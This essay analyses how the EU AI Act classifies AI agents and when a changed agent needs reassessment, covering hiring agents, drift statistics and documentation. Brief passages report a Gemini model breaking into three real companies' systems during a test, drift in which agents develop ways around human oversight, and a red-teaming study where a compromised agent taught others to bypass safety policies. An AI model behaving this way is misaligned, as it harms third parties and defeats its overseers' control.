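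The provider must assess a system's intended use before placing it on the market, but it cannot choose a purpose simply by declaring one. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in its current form, also covers sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A firm that sells a "correspondence assistant" and advertises it with a film of it shortlisting graduates has given it a recruitment purpose. Other companies can also change the purpose after release, which has legal consequences under Article 25.

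Many agents are sold for a specific purpose, unlike general agents, whose tasks are set by users at runtime. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents into nine categories, most named after a business function, such as customer service, recruitment, accounting or IT operations. A company that sells a recruitment agent knows the agent's class before it first runs. The agent's millions of possible tool sequences don't change that class, because they all serve recruitment.

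Even the provider of a general agent can know its intended purpose, which is the range of uses the provider offers it for, without knowing which task a user will choose. Similarly, a van rental firm does not know what its next customer will carry, but it knows whether its contract permits dangerous goods. A more serious difficulty arises if the provider offers the agent for everything. Its purpose then includes every use in Annex III, so its class is known in advance but covers far too much.

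### The Commission's reply

The European Commission accepts that consequence in the general principles of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Paragraph 12 covers systems whose instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, sales material or technical documentation present them as broadly applicable. Unless the provider consistently limits the use or excludes high-risk uses, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote the excluded use.

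The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and expects its standard to be hard to meet, since many providers advertise general-purpose AI for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome it as "much-needed clarity", but their summary is stricter than the Commission's text. They say a disclaimer fails if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable, whereas the Commission says it fails if the provider's presentation provides for or promotes those uses. Almost any office agent could feasibly rank job applicants, so hardly any disclaimer would work on the stricter reading, while a clear and consistent one can work under the Commission's wording.

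The legal basis of paragraph 12 is open to challenge. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, and the Commission repeats this distinction two paragraphs earlier. Yet in paragraph 12 it treats foreseeable uses as part of the intended purpose unless the provider has excluded them. A provider could argue in court that it did not intend its system for recruitment just because it didn't mention recruitment. The argument might succeed, since the guidelines do not bind the court.

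Nannini and colleagues described the resulting choice a month before the draft appeared. The operator of a general agent platform can restrict its purpose by contract and technical means, such as by excluding employment, credit and healthcare, or it can design for the strictest class it can foresee. Restricting the purpose looks much cheaper. If most providers do so, few general agents will be high-risk when sold, and the hard questions will arise when customers use them for excluded purposes.

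In paragraph 75 of the draft, in the part on Annex III, the European Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they form a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A component that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. This is meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a system into harmless parts, which was also the appliedAI Institute's concern about recruitment platforms. The Commission extends the principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

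Paragraph 90 repeats the rule without the proviso. Read literally, it makes the filter unavailable to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not the whole has a high-risk purpose. Withholding the filter would make no sense for a file converter in an agent that plans office parties, because a system with no use in Annex III does not need it. It could matter for an agent that works in a listed area but only prepares documents. Paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons, not agents. The drafters presumably meant paragraph 75 and its narrower rule.

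The text may still change. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not include their adoption in its 24 November list of official developments.

### The office agent ranks job applicants

Suppose the personnel manager at the office agent's company puts 80 applications in a shared folder and asks the agent for the best ten. The agent needs no new tool or permission. It reads the files, compares them with the job description and returns a list with reasons. Point 4(a) covers this because the agent is ranking candidates. The agent is also profiling them, because it evaluates their abilities from their personal data, so the filter is unavailable. The class stays the same even if the manager reads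 all ten files carefully before inviting anyone.

The legal requirements, and who must meet them, depend on what the agent's provider wrote before the sale. If the provider offered the agent for "any office task" without consistent limits, the agent was high-risk from the start on the Commission's reading. The provider should then have put it through a conformity assessment, and the employer is the deployer of a high-risk system. If the provider consistently limited the agent to invoices and correspondence, it was not high-risk when the employer bought it, but the employer may have made it high-risk afterwards.

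Article 25 governs the second situation. According to the European Commission's summary, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns an invoice agent into a recruitment agent changes its purpose in this way. The employer would then have to carry out the conformity assessment itself, even though it built neither the model nor the scaffold.

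The Digital Omnibus gives such an employer some help. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the amended Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A consistent exclusion of recruitment therefore keeps the agent out of the high-risk class and also removes the provider's duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer may then have a provider's duties but little of the information needed to carry them out.

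It is less clear whether a single request changes a system's purpose at all. The Act defines purpose by the provider's materials, which a manager does not change by typing one sentence. On a strict reading, she has misused the agent and her company is still a deployer. An employer that writes standing instructions for ranking applicants and tells its staff to use them has a much weaker claim that the purpose is unchanged. The draft sets no threshold for how much use would change it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and it would be useful to settle the question there before the rules for Annex III begin to apply.

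### Hiring divided among three agents

Now suppose an employer divides the work among three agents. An intake agent copies each CV into a table, with columns for degree, experience and languages. A checking agent finds rows with empty cells and writes to the applicants for the missing details. A calendar agent offers interviews to applicants whose rows are complete, in order of arrival, until the week is full.

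Each agent looks exempt on its own. The European Commission gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and says the same may hold for flagging incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them. Booking an interview is clerical work. But if the intake agent cannot place an applicant's foreign degree, it leaves the cell empty, and she receives a request for more information. By the time she replies, no interviews are left. The agents have together excluded her, although none of them assessed her suitability.

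Under paragraph 75, the three agents are a single high-risk system whose joint outputs decide who gets an interview. This result seems right, and it counters the criticism that the Act can only deal with separate artefacts. A calendar agent that the whole company uses, and that only books people a recruiter has already chosen, could stay outside the system as a genuinely separable function.

A single system also needs a provider. If one software firm sells the three agents together as a hiring product, that firm is the provider. If three firms sell them separately, none of them offers the combination. The employer is then the most likely provider, because it combined the agents and put the result into service for its own use, perhaps without realizing it had built a system.

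Delegation during a run is harder to classify by intended purpose. The checking agent might find an outside agent that verifies foreign degrees and hand it the doubtful cases. The Commission describes components "configured as intended to be used" for a purpose in Annex III, and that wording suits a workflow that somebody designed. Nobody configured the outside agent for this employer's hiring, and its owner may never have heard of the employer, but its answer can decide whether an applicant gets an interview. The outside agent is within the used boundary of the run, but it is unclear whether it is part of the system that the law classifies.

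### OpenAI's Dots

Dots are personal agents that OpenAI sells by subscription. Fortune (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Connecting a new account extends what a Dot can reach, but does not by itself change the Dot's intended purpose or class.

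Under the Commission's draft, the classification of Dots depends on how OpenAI presents them in its terms, policies, instructions and advertising. If the company offers them for almost any purpose, without consistent limits, they are high-risk, and OpenAI would have to show that they meet the requirements for uses as different as marking exams and scoring loan applicants. If it consistently excludes the uses in Annex III, they are not high-risk. A café owner who has her Dot sift applications for a waiter's job despite that exclusion is in the same position as the employer with the invoice agent, but with less legal help.

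The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer, so when someone uses a Dot at home, only the provider has duties, whatever the Dot's class. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include an online platform's tool that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need a job done, because the ranking affects their livelihoods. A Dot that compares five plumbers and books one does something similar for a single household. An advertisement that shows a Dot choosing a plumber could therefore affect the Dot's class more than its access to the user's bank account does, since shopping is not in Annex III.

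### Sorting agents by autonomy or by possible actions

That result seems odd enough to prompt a search for a better measure. One candidate is autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a paper for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Kevin Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user:

- L1, operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
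- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge or preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent works alone but needs consent in specified situations.
- L5, observer: the agent works alone while the user watches and can stop it.

One product can operate at several of these levels. The office agent pays invoices of up to €5,000 without approval, which is L5, and asks before paying larger ones, which is L4. When an invoice could belong to either of two budgets, it asks the manager which she prefers, which is L3. Customers can also change an agent's level through its settings, as with HubSpot's Breeze agents. A level describes a particular action under particular permissions, so a label for the whole product would have to be either the highest level it can reach or an average that describes none of its work. The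 scales also differ. Nannini and colleagues take their definition of full autonomy from an international standard on AI terms, and mention another scale with six levels.

A high autonomy level does not mean a high risk. An agent that files newsletters unattended is at L5 and can do little harm. An assistant that helps a recruiter rank applicants, one question at a time, may be at L2 and still keep someone from getting a job. The level indicates how likely a person is to catch a mistake, not how bad the mistake would be. It also overstates the protection from human review when an approver has begun to agree by reflex.

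The Act does consider autonomy in other decisions. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated a general-purpose model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. For high-risk systems, human oversight must be in proportion to the system's autonomy, risks and context.

Classifying agents by what they can do is a better approach than classifying them by intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on its domain, the type of external actions it takes and whose rights they affect. They consider the provider's basic task to be listing the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An assessor can compile much of this from the lists of tools and permissions, without relying on marketing material. The paper also proposes a runtime scheme in which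 each action belongs to a type of decision, each type to a business process and each process to a domain. A proposed action would inherit its legal and risk labels from the levels above. The scaffold could combine these labels with current information, such as the model's confidence, to decide how much human oversight the action needs.

A list of actions alone is a weak basis for classifying an agent because the same action can serve very different purposes. "Send an email" covers confirming a lunch and rejecting a job applicant. Nannini and colleagues' scheme can tell these apart because it links each action to a business process, but this means the scheme still depends on purpose. An agent with a web browser can do almost anything people do online, so a class based on its worst possible action would be as broad as the one in paragraph 12. The table compares the methods on four tasks, assuming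 that the provider offers the system for each task.

| Task | Class under the AI Act | Autonomy | Worst direct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| File newsletters unattended | Not high-risk | L5 | Misplace a message |
| Pay invoices up to €5,000 without approval | Not high-risk | L5 | Pay a criminal |
| Rank applicants together with a recruiter | High-risk | L2 | None |
| Estimate a loan applicant's chance of default (the credit model) | High-risk | Not an agent | None |

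The bottom two rows show why neither alternative could replace purpose as the basis for classification. A system that takes no action in the outside world can still do serious harm by producing a ranking or a score, because people act on its output. The payment row shows a limit of classifying by purpose, since an agent can lose a company a great deal of money without falling under Annex III. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company worried about its own losses needs a second classification, for which the agent's possible actions are a better basis than its purpose.

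### Whether the Act fits agents

The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", and Nannini and colleagues agree. They regard the lack of a legal category for agents as deliberate, since a law that regulates systems by function needs no new definition each time their design changes.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, by Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) of The Future Society, argues that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, with gaps in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. Most of these gaps concern what happens after classification. High-risk systems must be accurate, for example, but an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention has no single correct answer to measure it against. The Act's privacy protections are designed for developers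 who collect data at particular moments for defined purposes, whereas an agent gathers data continuously and carries it from one context to another. Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but this requirement does not cover private employment, so a company can use a high-risk hiring agent without having to make the assessment.

In their longer study, the same two researchers and Kolt share other scholars' doubts about the Act's assumptions that systems are bounded, risks are stable and roles are distinct. They find these assumptions workable for many conventional systems but "brittle" for agents.

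On classification alone, the Commission has the stronger argument. Its draft, which appeared two weeks after Gardhouse and Oueslati's article, gives a usable way to classify a general agent and agents that work together by design. The draft is not yet final, and its approach depends heavily on what providers write in their brochures. It also does not address the objections about accuracy, privacy and oversight, because classifying an agent correctly does not show that anyone can meet the requirements of its class. At a meeting on 16 November, according to Uuk, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as one possible subject for future work.

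Another dispute concerns systems that have no class because nobody has released them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that during a cybersecurity test at Google, a Gemini model guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope and got into the systems of three real companies. Asked about calls for new safeguards after several such incidents, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place". The Commission holds that the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

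Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have not settled whether the Commission's AI Office can use its powers on a model that is still being tested, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". A test that was supposed to stay in a laboratory but reached three companies fits neither description well. Article 6 does not help here, since an unreleased model has no instructions for use or sales material that would show its intended purpose.

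## When a changed agent needs a new assessment

A high-risk agent goes through its conformity assessment in one configuration, but its tools, model and memory keep changing afterwards. After each change, the provider has to decide whether the old assessment still covers the agent. Suppose the office agent's provider offers it for "any office task" without limits, which would make it high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Suppose also that it has passed its assessment and a company has used it for six months.

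### The definition of substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), which the European Commission reproduces on its help site, sets four conditions:

1. There is "a change to an AI system". The system includes the software around the model, so a new tool can qualify even if the model stays the same. The definition does not specify who has to make the change, or that anybody has to notice it.
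2. The change comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
3. The change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". A provider can therefore keep a change out of the category by describing and assessing it beforehand.
4. The change either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, or modifies the intended purpose that the provider had assessed.

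The European Union did not change this definition when it amended the Act in July 2026. If all four conditions hold, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the company that already uses it. The July amendments did change Article 43, and the European Commission's *Article 43* still shows the earlier wording. But *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), an October paper on a self-modifying credit agent, continues to rely on paragraph 4.

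The recital behind the rule sets a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system counts as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a change of operating system. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a change that merely could have affected compliance should not be enough to make a system count as new.

A new assessment need not repeat everything. The Act takes the concept from EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law lets a manufacturer keep the tests and documents for aspects the change did not affect, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE. For hiring, credit and most other uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, without a notified body.

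Several other terms describe changes without settling their legal status. A version update replaces one release of a component with another, perhaps only to correct a spelling mistake. Ordinary variation is the difference between runs of the same configuration. An agent that handles 90% of invoices correctly on average may get 17 out of 20 right in one batch and all 20 in the next. Drift is a lasting change in behaviour, such as a fall in that average to 85%, and it can happen with or without a version update. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes substantial modification as the point at which a "new" system emerges, and treats the provider's monitoring after release as partly a search for that point.

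### Adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues sort changes in an agent's behaviour by how they arise:

- Foreseen adaptation includes choosing from a documented list of tools, using what the agent has read earlier in a session, and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks.
- Learning after deployment changes the model's parameters, for example through further training on users' corrections. It may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it.
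- Emergent drift occurs when an agent finds unanticipated uses for its tools, accumulates memory that shifts how it works, goes beyond its documented tasks by combining tools, or develops ways around human oversight. The paper calls this the hardest case, because a provider that cannot detect the drift cannot tell whether its assessment still applies.

The division works for changes that arise while an agent operates, but it has no obvious place for changes that somebody orders, which include most of the changes to the office agent.

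| Change to the office agent | Who makes it | Place in the division | Probable result under Article 3(23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool for instant payments abroad | The employer | None, unless the assessed list of tools included it | Substantial, since it affects oversight and security |
| A model update | The company that supplies the model | None, unless the model learned from this agent's use | Depends on what the assessment covered and on the effect |
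| Six months of memory | The agent, note by note | Foreseen adaptation if the provider tested it, otherwise emergent drift | Depends on the effect, if the provider did not foresee it |
| A rewritten instruction | The employer | None | Substantial if it changes the purpose or removes a human check |
| A changed outside tool | The tool's operator | None | Unclear |

Schnurr discusses a case similar to a model update, in which the vendor of a recruitment system replaces the underlying general-purpose model and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. Article 43(4) has an exemption for systems that continue to learn, but Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not fit a supplier's new release well. The provider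 can still rely on Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes generally. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, writing for banks, propose a stricter rule. A bank would suspend an agent as soon as the supplier changed its model, and any edit to the agent's standing instructions would also trigger a new validation.

The memory case could fall under the special exemption. Saved notes adapt how the agent works even though its parameters stay the same, so a provider could argue that an agent with a memory "continues to learn". The exemption would then cover the notes only within limits the provider had set and documented in advance.

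Changing a few words of an agent's instructions can matter more than changing a page. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives a move from "decision support" to "automated decision" as an example of a changed purpose. An employer makes this move by replacing "suggest ten applicants" with "invite the best ten", whereas a new greeting for the agent's emails makes no legal difference.

Changes to outside tools fit the definition worst. When the publisher of postmark-mcp made the tool secretly copy every email, it damaged the security of any agent that used the tool, although the agents' providers and users had done nothing. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Read literally, this rule could make the publisher of an email tool the provider of an office agent it does not know exists, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.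 But if the tool is not part of the system, a harmful change to it is not a substantial modification at all. According to Schnurr, the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) offers a much simpler rule, which is to record the configuration as a digital fingerprint and treat any change to it as a substantial modification. But this would require a new assessment even after someone corrects a spelling mistake in a tool description. Schnurr doesn't want routine updates to count as substantial modifications, so that the paperwork doesn't deter providers from improving their systems. The project behind Schnurr's paper had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, although the views are Schnurr's own.

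### How many runs it takes to detect a change

Whichever rule applies, the provider needs to know whether a change has affected the agent's performance. Suppose the office agent handled 90% of invoices correctly before a model update, and the provider wants to find out whether the rate has fallen to 85%. The usual formula for the number of runs needed of each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

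where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty if nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real fall of this size four times in five. With the office agent's figures,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683.

The provider therefore needs about 680 runs of each version, or nearly 1,400 in all. Smaller falls take far more runs to detect. About 200 runs of each version are enough to detect a fall to 80%, but detecting a fall to 89% takes about 14,700 of each.

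The calculation assumes that every run clearly succeeds or fails, that runs are independent, that each version has a constant success rate, and that both versions receive the same mix of tasks. It also assumes that the provider makes only one comparison, planned in advance. Real invoices break some of these assumptions. If the agent misreads one supplier's layout, it will probably fail on all that supplier's invoices, so 680 runs would provide less information than 680 independent ones. A provider that repeats the test every week on fresh runs has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the agent never changes.

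At 200 invoices a month, the new version needs more than three months to complete its 683 runs. Suppose the success rate really has fallen to 85%, but the supplier releases another update after 300 runs and the rate returns to 90%. The 683 runs then come from two different agents, and their average success rate is about 88%. The test's chance of detecting the fall drops from 80% to about 25%. If the provider instead compares only the first 300 runs with the old version's 683, the chance is about 56%, so the provider may still never learn that its agent was worse for six weeks.

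A provider can compare the old and new versions better by giving both the same stored tasks in a copy of the working environment. If only the old version succeeds on 7% of the tasks and only the new version succeeds on 2%, about 280 tasks are enough to detect the drop in performance.

Both percentages are shares of all the tasks. The runs can take a night instead of three months, so the configuration has little time to change. This works only if the old model is still available and the copied tools and memory resemble the real ones.

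Even a clear statistical result does not settle the legal question, because the Act sets no percentage at which a fall in performance affects compliance. If the provider has documented a minimum of 80%, an agent that falls from 90% to 85% still meets it. A smaller fall could matter more if it mainly affects applicants with foreign degrees. If they make up a tenth of all applicants, the provider needs about 6,800 runs of each version to get 680 involving this group. Schnurr suggests that official guidance could include performance thresholds where feasible.

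### What studies of agent drift have measured

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index and applies it to 847 simulated multi-agent workflows: 412 in office automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. Rath modelled the agents on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old when the paper appeared in January. The workflows ran for between 5 and 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127, and the first 20 interactions of each served as its baseline.

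The index combines 12 measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

Each group score is the average of three measures, such as the similarity of answers to equivalent inputs, the order of tool calls, or how often a person has to intervene. A score of 1 means perfect stability. Rath calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions and counts it as drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

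In the simulation, the index fell below a looser threshold of 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Stable workflows completed 87.3% of their tasks and drifting ones 50.6%. By the formula above, detecting a fall that large would take only about two dozen runs of each version. Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, but some of that rise follows from the method, because the index Rath used to separate stable from drifting workflows includes the intervention rate. Workflows with an explicit long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability than those that relied on conversation history, which suggests that memory need not make an agent less stable.

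A single index can also hide a large change. An agent that scores 0.9 in three groups but only 0.4 for tool use has an index of 0.775. That is too high to count as drift under Rath's threshold, even though the agent now uses its tools quite differently.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested another kind of alarm on synthetic data for 17 agents, without running any model. The alarm converts an agent's written reasoning into numbers, averages these over validated runs, and measures how far recent runs have moved from that average. They require at least 500 validated runs for agents in the highest risk tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest. When they set the threshold in a common way, the alarm flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest tier. That method compares two halves of the validation sample, but in use the alarm compares 500 old runs with only 100 new ones, and the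 smaller sample varies more by chance. Once they matched the sample sizes, the alarm flagged none of the ten unchanged agents and all seven agents to which they had added a large artificial drift.

Nannini and colleagues call Rath's study "empirical", but its figures come from a simulation, and neither study observed deployed agents. The two papers provide ways to measure drift, and the second includes a useful warning about false alarms, but neither estimates how often or how fast deployed agents drift. Nannini and colleagues also cite a red-teaming study of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies. This is evidence that behaviour can spread between running agents under attack, not that agents gradually decline in normal work.

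### Whether untraceable drift keeps an agent off the market

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They reason that a provider must show that its agent still behaves within the limits of the original assessment. The provider cannot show this if the agent can leave those limits undetected, and so fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and post-market monitoring.

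The conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable". The paper lists measures that make drift traceable: snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, continuous comparison with the assessed baseline, thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and a written procedure for applying Article 3(23). Without such records, according to the paper, a provider cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation. The conclusion may not apply to a provider that takes these measures, though the paper adds that validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems do not yet exist.

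The need for a new assessment also depends on how small a change the provider has to detect. The Act defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. This suggests that providers have to notice harmful changes in time, which is a lower standard than proving that nothing has changed. No agent could meet a standard that required detecting any lasting change, since even a one-point fall takes thousands of runs to find. The credit model would fail it too, because the bank never learns how rejected applicants would have repaid. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which could make the standard more precise.

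The paper's criticism of the underlying product law is stronger. The Commission's guide treats a software change as substantial if it alters the product's functions in an unforeseen way, changes the hazard or raises the risk, and the product then becomes available on the market or enters service. The drafters were thinking of events like firmware updates. An agent whose memory grows a little every day has no single date of modification, and nobody supplies it again. Article 43(4) removes part of this difficulty because it also applies to systems that stay with their current user, but it does not establish when an agent's accumulated notes amount to a substantial modification.

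Nannini and colleagues described their conclusion as "the current legal position" in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August. They also acknowledge that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. The Omnibus has since postponed those dates, so the requirements they cite do not yet keep any agent off the market.

The postponement also gives design changes another legal effect. Under a recital of the Omnibus, a high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the cut-off date can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date. A new payment tool might well count as such a change, but it is doubtful that accumulated memory would. An older agent's behaviour could therefore change a great deal without the agent ever needing a first conformity assessment.

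### Approving a range of changes in advance

Jenkins and colleagues include among their open research questions what evidence is needed to recertify an agent after it is updated or connected to a new tool. Medical device regulators have a partial answer, the predetermined change control plan. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit such a plan to the Food and Drug Administration with its application to sell an AI-based device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

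The exemption for learning systems in Article 43(4) works similarly. It covers changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. But the provider of a hiring agent carries out its own assessment, so no regulator approves the range of changes beforehand. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider could be tempted to include almost every possible change in general terms.

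A useful plan for the office agent must be more specific. It could allow new read-only tools from named suppliers after a fixed set of tests. It could limit the memory's size and the kinds of notes it holds, and require the provider to test the agent with the memory full. It could also restrict edits to the instructions to a template that fixes the agent's purpose and the points at which a person must approve an action. A new payment tool is harder to include, because the provider would have to assess how it could lose money before knowing exactly how it works.

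A plan works well for model updates if the provider sets the pass mark correctly. Finding no significant difference between two versions is weak evidence that they are equally good. With 100 runs of each, the test above would miss a fall from 90% to 85% about four times in five. The plan should require evidence that success has not fallen by more than a stated margin. The provider would need about 570 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of passing, assuming a five-point margin, a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and a true success rate of 90% for both. The provider should also compare each update with the version it originally assessed. If the plan only limits each update to losing one point against its predecessor, ten updates can take the agent from 90% to 80%. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, but acknowledges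 that this would add to the burden.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* applies the idea to the scaffold of a credit agent. The agent can change its own scaffold only through a fixed set of edits, a fixed library and a fixed rule for admitting changes. The provider can describe all three in the technical documentation before release. A log records every admitted and rejected change, so an examiner can check whether the agent kept to the plan.

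This approach requires someone to hold back a change until it has passed the tests. The office agent's provider can hold back changes to its own scaffold, and to the model if the supplier keeps the old version available, but not to a remote tool whose operator replaces the code overnight. A plan also cannot list emergent drift in advance, but it can set limits on results and require someone to stop an agent that exceeds them.

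A change that follows one system's plan can still make another system perform worse. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and others use its score to advise on anaesthetics and to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The alarm system now receives scores in a different range from the one its provider tested, so it may perform worse even though it has not changed. The office agent faces the same risk when the outside agent that checks its suppliers changes. Schnurr finds that the Act says little about how companies in such a chain should notify each other of changes.

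## What a document about an agent has to record

A provider needs a description of an agent as it was on the day of its assessment to check later whether the agent has changed. Customers, auditors and the other companies in a chain of systems need one too. Most AI documentation still follows formats that researchers designed for a single trained model, and these cover only part of an agent's configuration.

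### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card, a short document that describes a trained model's intended use, performance for different groups of people and limitations. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the proposal to 2018. Other formats followed, including IBM's FactSheets for AI services in 2019 and data cards for datasets in 2022. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) sums up the common principle, which is that a system should come with a structured account of how its makers built it and how it behaves.

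System cards extended documentation from the model to the whole product. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes them as summaries of a deployed system's risks, safeguards and performance. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, Meta formalised the idea on the grounds that risk arises at every stage, from data to model to product.

| Document | What it records | What it leaves out of the office agent |
|---|---|---|
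| Model card | Intended use, test data, performance by group, limitations | The employer's instructions, the twelve tools, the €5,000 payment limit, the memory |
| Data card | Where a dataset came from and how people collected it | The mail, records and web pages that the agent reads while it works |
| System card | Risks, safeguards and test results for the system as released | Whatever the customer connects, permits or rewrites afterwards |

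*A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares four open-source scaffolds and concludes that the same language model makes a completely different agent in each. All four agents would have the same model card, even though Hermes feeds skills back into its memory and OpenClaw offers more than 30 chat channels.

*Policy Cards* objects that model cards and system cards describe how developers trained and tested a system but don't set out the rules it must follow in use. The office agent's customer needs to know that a person must approve any payment above €5,000, and an auditor needs to know what evidence of the approval should exist.

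Model cards are still useful for documenting the model underlying an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Good documentation of these families would therefore help the customers of most agents on the market.

### What the AI Agent Index found

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, is the most detailed survey of what developers publish about their agents. It has 45 fields for each of its 30 products, including the company behind the product, its technical design and its safety. Seven researchers filled in the fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% replied, and the replies contained substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

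Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmark results, programmes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. Across 30 products, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share of entries without public information was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information on third-party testing for 23.

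Staufer and colleagues report that only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the same paper, they count only two, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The counts may differ because, for Claude Code's safety evaluations, their entry cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

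An empty field does not prove a company did no work. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm try to break into its Breeze product but published neither the method nor the results. An empty incidents field may mean nothing went wrong. The researchers also left out evaluations of the underlying model, so a product can score badly even if its model's developer has published hundreds of pages. That exclusion suits the purpose of the index, since readers can learn little from an evaluation of the model alone about the tools, memory and permissions that a company adds.

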